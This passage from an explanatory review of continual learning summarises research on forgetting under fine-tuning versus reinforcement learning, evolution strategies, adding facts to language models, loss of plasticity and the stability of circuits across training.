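To find the cause, the researchers used a small image network that they could train about 500 times per method. They first trained it to sort pictures of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. In the digit task, any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0 or 8. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

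They tried to predict the forgetting from various measures of change. The table shows R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖old) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Size of the weight change, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
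| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

KL divergence on the new task therefore predicted the loss of performance on the old task almost perfectly, without any data from the old task. The fit was weaker for the language models (R² = 0.71), which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in the estimates.

A further test separated the effect of divergence from that of the training method. For each digit, the researchers calculated the correct labels that would change the network's original outputs least, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. In this small setting, supervised fine-tuning was harmful only when its labels moved the network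 far from its original outputs.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close

The digit task also illustrates the theory. Suppose that, given a 4, the network assigns a probability of 12 per cent to each of the five even labels and 8 per cent to each odd label. To be right every time, it has to move all the probability to even labels. One way is to drop the odd labels and raise each even label to 20 per cent. KL(new‖old) is then ln(0.20/0.12), or 0.51. Supervised fine-tuning that labels every even digit 0 puts all the probability on that label, which gives a divergence of ln(1/0.12), or 2.12. Both networks get every answer right, but the second has moved much further from the original distribution.

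Shenfeld and colleagues prove that removing the wrong answers from a model's output distribution and rescaling the rest gives the closest distribution that is never wrong. A reinforcement-learning step moves the model toward this distribution, because it samples the model's own answers and strengthens the correct ones in proportion to how often the model already gives them. Repeated steps converge to the closest perfect solution the model can represent. Shenfeld and colleagues call this preference for close solutions "RL's Razor".

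The proof requires assumptions about the set of possible models that neural networks don't generally satisfy. It also concerns KL(new‖old), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(old‖new), though the two predicted it about equally well in the digit task. More importantly, the proof explains why the model stays close to the old model on the new task, but not why this protects old tasks. The researchers say they lack a mechanism for that. They did find that training steps with a larger KL change pointed more in the direction that raised the loss on clothing, but it remains unclear why.

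### Retaining by Doing

Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison at the same time but reached a different view of the cause. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested each model on the other tasks, on harder mathematics and on two sets of safety questions. Each cell gives the change on the trained task, in percentage points, then the average change on the others.

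| Model and method | Instructions | Knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | +25.2, −27.8 | +11.1, −38.5 | +25.5, −36.4 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | +18.4, −3.4 | +14.6, +0.2 | +60.4, +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | +24.2, −5.6 | +9.4, −14.6 | +10.4, −29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | +17.0, −0.2 | +8.4, −0.2 | +29.2, +0.3 |

Experiments that removed parts of GRPO one at a time tested which part limited forgetting. GRPO often includes a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, but leaving it out made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instructions. REINFORCE, an older and simpler method that doesn't compare answers within a group, learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. This left on-policy data as the remaining candidate.

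Shenfeld and colleagues had also concluded, from different experiments, that reinforcement learning gets its advantage from on-policy data rather than from learning from mistakes. They trained one model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, and it forgot as little as a model trained with GRPO. A method that did use wrong answers, but took them from another model, behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

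The studies disagree about how closely KL divergence tracks forgetting. Across their smaller models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two, equivalent to an R² of 0.27. The fairer comparison is with the R² of 0.71 for language models, because the R² of 0.96 comes from a small image network and a curved fit. Even that difference may be partly due to how Chen and colleagues pooled their results. Divergences on Countdown ran to several hundred or more for supervised fine-tuning, while some on the knowledge task were below 10, so a single straight line would fit badly even if the relation held well within each task.

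Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on answers from a larger Llama model and one on correct answers that the model itself had generated before training began. In four of six comparisons, the version with the larger KL divergence forgot less, which pooling doesn't explain. GRPO, by contrast, had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in all six. KL divergence thus separates reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning very well, but is a poor guide to which of two supervised runs will cause more forgetting.

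*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also found an inconsistent relation between divergence and forgetting. Larger divergence went with more forgetting on one data set, but often with less forgetting on another. Each correlation came from only six training runs, so neither is strong evidence.

Training a model on its own earlier answers also tests the theory. Keeping only the original model's correct answers gives exactly the distribution that Shenfeld and colleagues proved to be closest to the original among those that are always correct. Yet training on those answers caused severe forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. After training on the knowledge task, the smallest Llama model lost 35 points on other tasks, and its divergence from the original was nearly ten times that under GRPO. The target distribution was close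 to the original model, but training evidently moved the model further away. Two passes over a fixed set of answers may have taught the model those particular wordings at the expense of others that were equally correct.

Chen and colleagues could largely prevent this by generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data. The model then reached an accuracy similar to or higher than that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with little or no forgetting. This costs less than generating new answers at every step, as reinforcement learning does. (Rehearsal can help as well: *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a more than sevenfold reduction in forgetting from replay combined with a KL penalty.)

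### When the model's own data are not enough

On-policy training doesn't always protect old behaviour. Chen and colleagues simulated a model as one or two bell curves that had to move towards a new task. A single curve had to leave the old task to reach the new one, and reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the overlap with the old task (0.70) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.64). With two curves, reinforcement learning moved one to the new task and left the other mostly in place, while supervised fine-tuning lost 0.12 of the overlap. When the new task was far from both curves, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting.

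Language models can do many things at once, so the version with two curves is probably the better analogy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar advantage for reinforcement learning mathematically. In that analysis, however, the target for reinforcement learning explicitly includes the old behaviour, while supervised fine-tuning without replay fits only the new data. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that such a comparison depends on the targets as well as the training objectives.

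The advantage may also shrink in ordinary practice. Harmon and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning caused similar amounts of forgetting in the models they tested. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning on broad data can cause much less forgetting than the narrow fine-tuning in the controlled experiments. The result doesn't contradict those experiments, because Harmon and colleagues didn't compare the two methods from the same starting point on the same questions.

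### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies train a model without computing gradients. The software makes copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and scores the copies' answers. It then moves the original weights toward those of the copies that scored well. This takes less memory than gradient descent, which makes it attractive for training a model after release.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested evolutionary strategies on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, using 30 noisy copies of the model per step. The method came within about four points of GRPO on four mathematics and reasoning tasks. To measure forgetting, they trained the model on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. With evolutionary strategies, Countdown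 accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10 per cent below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO.

Evolution strategies also moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did. They changed most of the weights, whereas GRPO left about 95 per cent practically unchanged. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to this difference. But in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly. They also found that reinforcement learning left many weights unchanged because the number format rounded away small updates. With a more precise format, the same training changed weights throughout the network and worked just as well.

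A large change in the weights can be harmless if it is in directions that barely affect the outputs, the flat directions in the curvature formula for forgetting. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Training with evolution strategies changed the weights of three models a lot, yet on average the models became more likely to solve problems from five other tasks at least once in 32 attempts, whereas training with GRPO made them less likely to. The paper also argues that Abdi and colleagues' result is hard to distinguish from overfitting because they used one model, one small training set and one test of forgetting.

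Training may also cause forgetting that KL divergence on the new task doesn't measure. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), a model learned several tasks in sequence. After the first task, evolution strategies had shifted the model's outputs on that task by 0.21 nats, compared with 0.38 for GRPO. But over the whole sequence, the shift on other tasks averaged 53 per cent of the shift on the trained task under evolution strategies, compared with 23 per cent under GRPO. The 53 per cent figure varied widely between runs, and a shift in outputs doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. If the pattern holds, Shenfeld and colleagues' predictor would underestimate forgetting under evolution strategies, because it measures only the shift on the new task.

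### Writing facts into the weights

The simplest kind of continual learning is learning one new fact after another. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by training Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion weights on twenty invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They usually trained on each fact with low-rank adaptation, then merged the added weights into the model before training on the next.

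The study compared two kinds of training data. One repeated a single sentence in two formats, and the other had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with what is normally true.

The researchers separated reciting a fact from using it by grading each answer twice. For example, one question asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Stating the melting rule is enough to pass the lenient grading, but to pass the strict grading, the model must conclude that the vessel would melt. Just after learning a fact from the repeated sentence, a model scored 26 to 28 points higher on the lenient grading than on the strict one. When it learned from varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points.

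Training on the same sentence for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact. With that longer training, 24 different ways of asking for or restating the fact reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, although none of them showed the model a conclusion drawn from the fact. *Do Language Models Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?* (Shah, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models can retrieve single facts added after pretraining but struggle to reason through several of them.

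The kind of data had an even larger effect on how long the facts lasted. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's strict accuracy on questions about the first 19 facts after it had learned all 20. In the two distillation methods, the teacher is a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities without the fact in its own prompt.

| Training for every fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
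|---|---|
| One sentence, repeated | 1% |
| Distillation on answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's own answers | 27% to 31% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on varied examples | 46% |

On-policy data again beat off-policy data when the rest of the method was the same. But supervised fine-tuning on varied examples did better than both, so on-policy data aren't always the best choice for adding facts. With a second set of invented facts, the first and last figures were 3 and 37 per cent.

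O'Neill and colleagues found that how well a model retained a fact depended on the later training data and hardly at all on how the model had first learned the fact. They independently varied the data for one fact and for the ten facts taught after it. However the model had learned the first fact, it answered 8 or 9 per cent of questions about it correctly when the later facts came as repeated sentences, and 44 to 48 per cent when they came as varied examples.

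O'Neill and colleagues didn't control how far each update moved the weights, and 24 steps on one sentence moved them further than 24 steps on varied examples. Some of the benefit of variety may therefore come from smaller updates. Overlap between updates doesn't seem to be the main problem. When the researchers added a penalty that made each new update overlap less with earlier ones, accuracy on questions that required using the facts rose only from 44 to 47 per cent.

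Many of the lost facts had left traces. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated sentences failed every question about a fact. The original training had made the fact's sentence more likely, and the model kept a median of 69 per cent of that increase in log-probability. Recovering the facts would be stronger evidence, since a sentence can become more likely without the model being able to use what it states. In about 69 per cent of its wrong answers, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. It had probably learned to favour its newest answers, like the image network that called every cat a lorry.

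Learning twenty facts from varied examples also lowered the average score on a small set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions from 81 to 62 per cent. This drop is much larger than most of the losses that Harmon and colleagues found after whole stages of training.

An earlier version of the paper, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), followed facts through twenty to one hundred later writes. Its abstract states that none of the interventions tested kept earlier facts reachable, but gives no accuracy for the longest sequences. It also reports that damage to unrelated abilities tracked KL divergence from the original model, in line with RL's Razor. The revised paper stops at twenty writes and leaves longer sequences to future work.

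In both versions, the models could still use the facts when given them in the prompt. After twenty writes with varied examples, the model answered about 46 per cent of the questions that required using an earlier fact. With the fact in its prompt, the same model answered 77 per cent.

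## How a network can lose its ability to learn

Forgetting harms tasks a network has already learned, while loss of plasticity harms tasks it has yet to learn. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, measure plasticity as the share of the loss on a new task that k training steps remove:

gain = (loss before − loss after k steps) / loss before

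A network that cuts its loss from 2.0 to 0.5 has a gain of 0.75, while one that cuts it from 2.0 to 1.8 has a gain of 0.1. Many studies instead compare the trained network with a fresh one that starts from random weights and gets the same training on the new task.

A network can forget old tasks without losing its ability to learn new ones, and it can lose that ability without forgetting. If a developer replaces all the weights with random ones before each task, the network forgets everything but learns every task as well as a fresh network would. A network that still trains on all its old data should not forget it, but can still learn new material badly. Both cases occur in the experiments below.

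### Two thousand image tasks

The best-known demonstration is *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a preprint first posted in 2023 by a University of Alberta group that includes Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. The group turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long sequence of tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses, by making 250 passes through 1,200 small images. The researchers then tested it on 200 other images and moved on to two different categories. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy on new tasks meant that the network was learning less well.

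Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. A linear network has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixel values. The largest of the three learning rates shown gave the highest accuracy on the first two tasks, but accuracy later fell below the linear network's. With the two smaller rates, accuracy first rose, then fell to just above the linear network's. The results are averages over 30 runs, and one of the researchers reproduced them independently to rule out a programming error.

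The linear network could not deteriorate in this experiment, because its only weights were the output weights, which the researchers reset before each task. But linear networks also seem to keep their plasticity without resets. Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado (2024), in *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features*, proved that with enough steps per task, a linear model's remaining error has a limit that does not depend on what it learned before. The proof assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so it has a single lowest point, which gradient descent can reach from anywhere. They also trained networks on handwritten digits with random labels that changed every 100 passes. Networks with the usual nonlinear units learned the first few tasks much better than linear ones but eventually did worse, whatever their depth. Networks with up to 16 linear layers kept learning, so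 the loss of plasticity seems to come from the nonlinear units rather than from depth.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the Alberta work, includes a second experiment that separates loss of plasticity from forgetting. An 18-layer network first learned five categories of small photographs, then ten, and so on up to 100, always training on all the categories so far. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a fresh network trained on the same categories. Earlier training helped at first but lowered accuracy after 40 categories, and by the end the old network's accuracy was 5 per cent lower than the fresh one's. Forgetting is a poor explanation for this, since the old network kept training on the earlier categories.

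### Atari games

In reinforcement learning, the loss can be far more severe. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Rainbow, a program that plays Atari games well when trained on each one separately. They had a single network cycle through five games, playing each for 20 million frames before moving to the next. On most games, the network learned more slowly each time it returned and finished with a worse score, until in some cases it no longer improved at all.

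Forgetting alone would not have produced this result, because a program that had completely forgotten a game would still learn it as well as on its first visit. Abbas and colleagues plotted this baseline by repeating the scores from the first visit, not by running such a program, and Rainbow scored below it. They suspect that Rainbow was both forgetting the games and losing its ability to learn.

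The experiments took weeks, so each curve averages only five runs. The researchers present them as showing that such failures can happen, not that they always will. Milder changes did less harm. When the program cycled through variants of a single game, it clearly lost plasticity in Breakout, but in Freeway it recovered faster on later visits and beat its earlier scores. In Space Invaders it kept playing well in all but one variant.

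### Units that stop responding

The weights are the main difference between an old network and a fresh one, so researchers look there for the cause. One possible cause is dead units. The most common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit computes 0.5x − 1 and its input x is always between 0 and 1. The sum is never above −0.5, so the output is always zero and the unit is dead. A small change to the 0.5 or the −1 leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is also zero and gradient descent does not change them. In deeper layers, changes to earlier layers may revive the unit by giving it different inputs.

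Abbas and colleagues found signs of this in Rainbow. On successive visits to the game Alien, fewer units were active, gradients shrank and the weights changed less, even though the loss stayed large. They largely restored continual learning by using a type of unit with two outputs, the positive part of its sum and the positive part of the sum's negative, so that one of the two is nearly always active.

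Dohare and colleagues counted dead units in an experiment that needed less computation. A network learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled in a new way for each task. At one learning rate, up to 25 per cent of the units were dead after 800 tasks.

### Growing weights, fewer dimensions and uneven curvature

The average size of the weights also grew throughout that experiment. Large weights can slow learning in networks that normalise their activations. Doubling all the weights into a normalised layer does not change its output, but a training update of the same size then changes the direction of those weights only about half as much.

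A third suspect is that the activations come to vary in only a few dimensions, which means that many units carry nearly the same information. The effective rank measures this. The researchers record the activations for many inputs in a table, and a standard decomposition gives the strength of each independent pattern in it. With pᵢ as pattern i's share of the total strength, the effective rank is:

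exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97 per cent of the strength and the other three have 1 per cent each, the effective rank is 1.18. A network with such a low effective rank can still do its current task, but it has few patterns that a new task could build on.

The fourth possible cause is uneven curvature of the loss. Suppose the curvature is 100 along one direction in the space of weights and 1 along another. A learning rate above 0.02 makes each step along the steep direction overshoot further than the last, so training diverges. At 0.02, each step removes only 2 per cent of the remaining distance along the flat direction, and halving that distance takes about 34 steps. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, a single step at a learning rate of 1 would reach the minimum. Dohare and colleagues suggest, based on theory rather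 than measurement, that growing weights make the curvature more uneven in this way.

It is harder to say whether these changes cause the loss of plasticity or merely accompany it. Dohare and colleagues tested several standard techniques on the scrambled digits. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, and Shrink and Perturb does the same but also adds a little random noise to the weights. Dropout randomly switches units off during training. Adam, the usual choice for large networks, adapts the step size for each weight. The table compares these techniques with plain gradient descent.

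| Technique | Weights | Dead units | Effective rank | Loss of plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | Stop growing | Keep increasing | Lower | Smaller |
| Shrink and Perturb | Stop growing | Fewer | Lower | Almost none |
| Dropout | Similar | Similar | Similar | Larger |
| Adam | Similar | About 60% | Much lower | Far larger |

Low effective rank can't be the whole cause of a network's lost ability to learn, because both of the techniques that helped had lower effective rank. Dropout made the problem worse without affecting any of the three measures, so something else must also be involved.

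Wang and colleagues prove that a network can score well on measures such as effective rank and still be unable to learn. In their example, the correct output is 1 for one input, −1 for another and 0 for the rest. The network's output weights are all zero, and its hidden units respond identically to the two inputs with nonzero targets. Those inputs' contributions to the gradient of each output weight cancel, so the gradient is zero and no learning rate helps. Yet with 100 inputs, the effective rank is 98. A fresh network with enough hidden units would very probably eliminate almost all the error in one step.

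The example is deliberately artificial, but the weakness it shows is general. Effective rank depends only on the inputs, while a network's ability to learn a task also depends on the correct answers. Wang and colleagues therefore propose "optimization readiness", which multiplies the strength of the gradient on the new task by its consistency across batches of examples. Under standard assumptions about the smoothness of the loss, this measure guarantees a minimum improvement from the next training step. On the scrambled digits and an artificial regression problem, it was also more reliable than the older measures at ranking networks by their ability to learn. However, it requires labelled examples of the new task, so it can't guarantee in advance that a network will be able to learn whatever comes next.

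### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps ordinary gradient descent but occasionally replaces a little-used unit with a fresh one. After each training step, the software does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It updates each unit's usefulness score. The unit's current contribution is the size of its output times the summed sizes of its outgoing weights, and the new score is 0.99 times the old score plus 0.01 times this contribution.
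2. It sets aside units that are too new to judge, such as those less than 1,000 steps old.
3. It multiplies the number of remaining units by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a counter.
4. When the counter passes 1, it resets the unit with the lowest score and subtracts 1 from the counter. The unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights become zero.

Suppose a unit outputs 0.5 and has outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4. The absolute values of the weights add up to 0.6, so the unit's contribution is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If its score was 0.1, the score moves 1% of the way toward 0.3, to 0.102. Because the score changes slowly, one unusual input can't determine whether a unit is kept.

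Resets are rare. In the experiment with 100 photo categories, the last hidden layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001. The counter therefore rose by about 0.005 per step, and the software reset one unit in that layer roughly every 200 steps.

A reset barely changes the network's output, because the old unit had a low score, so removing it takes little from the next layer, and the new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it adds nothing at first. The new unit can still learn, because the gradient for an outgoing weight depends on the unit's output and the error, neither of which has to be zero. Once the outgoing weights have changed, the incoming weights start to receive gradients too. The new unit's score starts at zero, so it needs the period of protection in step 2.

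Continual backpropagation scores units only on recent inputs, so it may erase a unit that matters for an old task because that unit looks useless during a new one. It therefore addresses plasticity but does not by itself prevent forgetting.

It maintained plasticity on the ImageNet tasks, with the best accuracy of all the methods tested, and eliminated the deficit in the experiment with 100 categories. In reinforcement learning, it needed a little L2 regularisation, without which the results depended too much on the exact settings.

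Dohare and colleagues found that L2 regularisation, which adds no randomness, let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. Their results therefore don't fully support their conclusion that lasting plasticity requires a random component in addition to gradient descent.

### Whether ordinary training methods solve the problem

The success of L2 regularisation raises the objection that networks lose plasticity mainly when training lacks standard safeguards. Language models are normally trained with layer normalisation and weight decay, a close relative of L2 regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Clare Lyle and colleagues reported in 2024 that the two together were highly effective at maintaining plasticity on artificial tasks and Atari games.

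But these safeguards aren't always enough. The network that learned 100 photo categories used weight decay and batch normalisation, a related technique, and still fell behind a fresh one. On the scrambled digits, another form of normalisation helped at first but later made the decline steeper. The type of normalisation and the strength of the weight decay both seem to matter.

A network can lose its ability to learn even when its data change gradually. Dohare and colleagues ran a regression problem in which the inputs drifted one bit at a time, and error eventually rose with all six types of unit they tried. Their network had only five hidden units and had to imitate one with 100, so it could never match the larger network on all inputs at once. Abrupt changes seem to make the problem worse, since the losses were mild with variants of one Atari game. Critics can object that real data rarely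 change as abruptly as a switch from cats and houses to stop signs and school buses.

Stronger evidence comes from a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk with proximal policy optimization while the floor's friction stayed the same. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed every attempt. The training data still changed, because the robot had different experiences as its way of walking changed. Reinforcement learning always involves this kind of change, which may be one reason it produces such severe failures.

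### Overtrained language models

Language models go through far more training than any of these networks before fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. More pretraining always improved the base model. After fine-tuning, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on a test of following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on a set of science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token version was no better than one pretrained on half as much text. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in models with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

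Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, the damage grew steadily with the length of pretraining. A simplified model with two linear layers shows why more training can eventually increase the final loss. It learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s², but the noise then disturbs that feature and adds cs to the loss, where c depends on the amount of noise. If c is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the final loss by 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.25 lowers the loss by 0.0625 but adds 0.125, so the final loss rises by 0.0625.

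Much of the harm from overtraining that Springer and colleagues relate to loss of plasticity looks more like forgetting. When they trained OLMo-1B to handle images, longer pretraining kept improving its score on the new task, but its older abilities suffered more. They also fine-tuned small models on six tasks, choosing the best learning rate for each new task. Very long pretraining eventually worsened the models' predictions of ordinary web text for four of the tasks, but worsened performance on the new task itself for only two. The overtrained models' lower score for following instructions could come from either problem, since a model needs its older abilities to answer well.

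In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) describe overtrained models as more plastic, meaning that they learn new features and lose old ones more quickly. They attribute this to sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. In plain gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2 divided by the learning rate, so cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit from 20 to 200. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle where sharpness is higher. Fine-tuning steps of the same size then damage old abilities more.

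It isn't certain that language models follow this rule, because they train with more complicated methods. Nor can the final learning rate be the whole story. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero for every one of their small models, and those with longer pretraining were still more fragile. (They did spend more steps at low rates, so the decay may have contributed.)

### A direct test in language models

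In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) ran a more direct test of the ability to learn. They trained models with 5 to 314 million weights, excluding the table that turns tokens into numbers, on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how fast its error fell, and discarded the copy. The models used layer normalisation and a weight decay of 0.1, the usual value.

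At first, experience with other languages made most of the models better at learning Vietnamese. Eventually every model passed its best point and began to get worse. The two smallest did so right after the first cycle, and one with 83 million weights after the seventh. A power law fits the turning point reasonably well:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

P is the number of weights, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks the model can train on before it starts to get worse. Doubling P multiplies T by about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the predicted turning point is about 1.8 trillion tokens, close to where overtraining appeared in OLMo-1B. For 7 billion weights it is about 9 trillion, which is consistent with overtraining not appearing at 3 trillion. Some commercial models have already trained past their predicted turning points. Springer and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B trained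 on 15 trillion tokens, and its predicted turning point is roughly 10 trillion.

That prediction concerns a model about 25 times larger than any in the experiment, and passing the turning point doesn't mean that learning breaks down. By its best point, the model with 314 million weights had become only about 1.5 per cent better at learning Vietnamese, and its later decline was small enough that differences between the training languages could obscure it. The measure also averages the error over all of the Vietnamese training, so it doesn't distinguish a worse starting point from slower learning. The researchers compared each model with its own performance after the first cycle, so the results don't show that it learned worse than a fresh network.

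The gradual decline didn't depend on switching languages. Three of the smaller models also got worse when all eight languages were mixed throughout, though the one with 27 million weights took 475 billion tokens to fall below its first result, compared with 320 billion when the languages were switched.

None of the usual explanations accounted for the decline. In one model, the average weight shrank for twelve cycles while the model got worse at learning Vietnamese. In another, over 95 per cent of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, but the share of such units stopped rising early in a smaller model that lost more plasticity.

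Stronger weight decay during pretraining may help a network keep its ability to learn. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Values above the usual 0.1 generally gave better results after fine-tuning. For a model with one billion weights and 140 tokens of pretraining per weight, 0.1 gave the base model that predicted text best, but 0.3 gave the best performance on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. A developer who compared only the base models would therefore have discarded the one that did better after fine-tuning.

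## Which learned circuits stay fixed and which change

A network can keep a skill through further training even as its weights change. Researchers who study the internals of such networks disagree about how much stays the same, partly because "fixed" can mean four things.

A developer can freeze a weight by leaving it out of every update. Low-rank adaptation freezes all of a model's original weights, so no training data can change them.

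An unconstrained weight can also stay the same during training because its gradient is zero. In the two-weight network, training on example A left the second weight unchanged, but the first step on example B changed it.

A computation can stay the same while its parts change. Suppose two units each pass on half of an input, and the output is the sum of the two. If training raises one unit's share to 0.9 and lowers the other's to 0.1, both weights have changed, but the output is the same.

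What a network learns early can be hard to change later, even if its weights can still be updated and the new data favour different behaviour.

Animals also have circuits that exist before any learning. In a 2019 paper, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that most animal behaviour depends on such innate wiring. Spiders, for example, are born ready to hunt. The human genome holds about a gigabyte of information, far too little to list the roughly hundred trillion connections in a brain, so it must contain compact rules for wiring the brain. Evolution selected rules that produce useful circuits, and an animal's learning starts from those circuits.

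By default, a neural network has no division between circuits that stay fixed and circuits that change. Its weights start out random, and gradient descent doesn't mark which of them should last. Developers can add a division by freezing some weights or training them more slowly. Otherwise, how much a weight changes depends on the data, the network's design and what the network has already learned.

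### How researchers find a circuit

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a graph to find its circuits. The nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feedforward layers, which process each token separately. An edge connects two nodes if the later one uses the earlier one's output. The circuit for a task is the smallest part of the graph that reproduces the model's behaviour on it.

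A standard test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In a corrupted version, Mary gives the drink, so the answer becomes "John". Researchers run the model on the original sentence but replace the signal on every edge outside the proposed circuit with the signal from the corrupted version. If the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", the circuit can do the task without the rest of the network.

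Testing every edge individually would take too long, so the software estimates each edge's importance from gradients. It multiplies the change in the edge's signal between the two sentences by the average slope of the loss over that change. If the signal changes from 2 to 5 and the average slope is 0.4, the edge scores 1.2. The software then searches for the smallest set of high-scoring edges that retains at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

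Researchers call the retained share the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = performance of the circuit alone ÷ performance of the full model

A circuit that answers 73 per cent of questions correctly, in a model that answers 82 per cent, has a faithfulness of 0.89, the ratio of the two. Faithfulness doesn't measure how well the model itself performs, so if a model gets only 20 per cent of its sums right, a circuit that also gets 20 per cent right has a faithfulness of 1.

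### Changing heads and a stable algorithm

Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits through the pretraining of Pythia, a family of open language models. Pythia's developers saved each model's weights at 154 points over 300 billion tokens of training. Tigges and colleagues studied four simple tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

They examined the John and Mary task most closely. In the finished models, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Other heads pass this on to "name-mover" heads, which pick out the other name and copy it to the output. Another group lowers the probability of the repeated name.

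In the model with 160 million weights, one attention head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as days of the week, lost that role late in training, just as a head six layers later acquired it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable because other heads took over these functions.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each of its steps mattered throughout training. They divided the effect of disabling the heads responsible for a step by the effect of disabling everything that could influence that step. The ratios were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that choose the name, and they didn't shift dramatically when heads changed roles.

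This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist when the components that implement it change, but it comes from one easy task and one family of models. Pretraining also draws on the same mix of text throughout, so the model keeps being trained on the skill. The result is therefore little evidence of what happens when the training data change.

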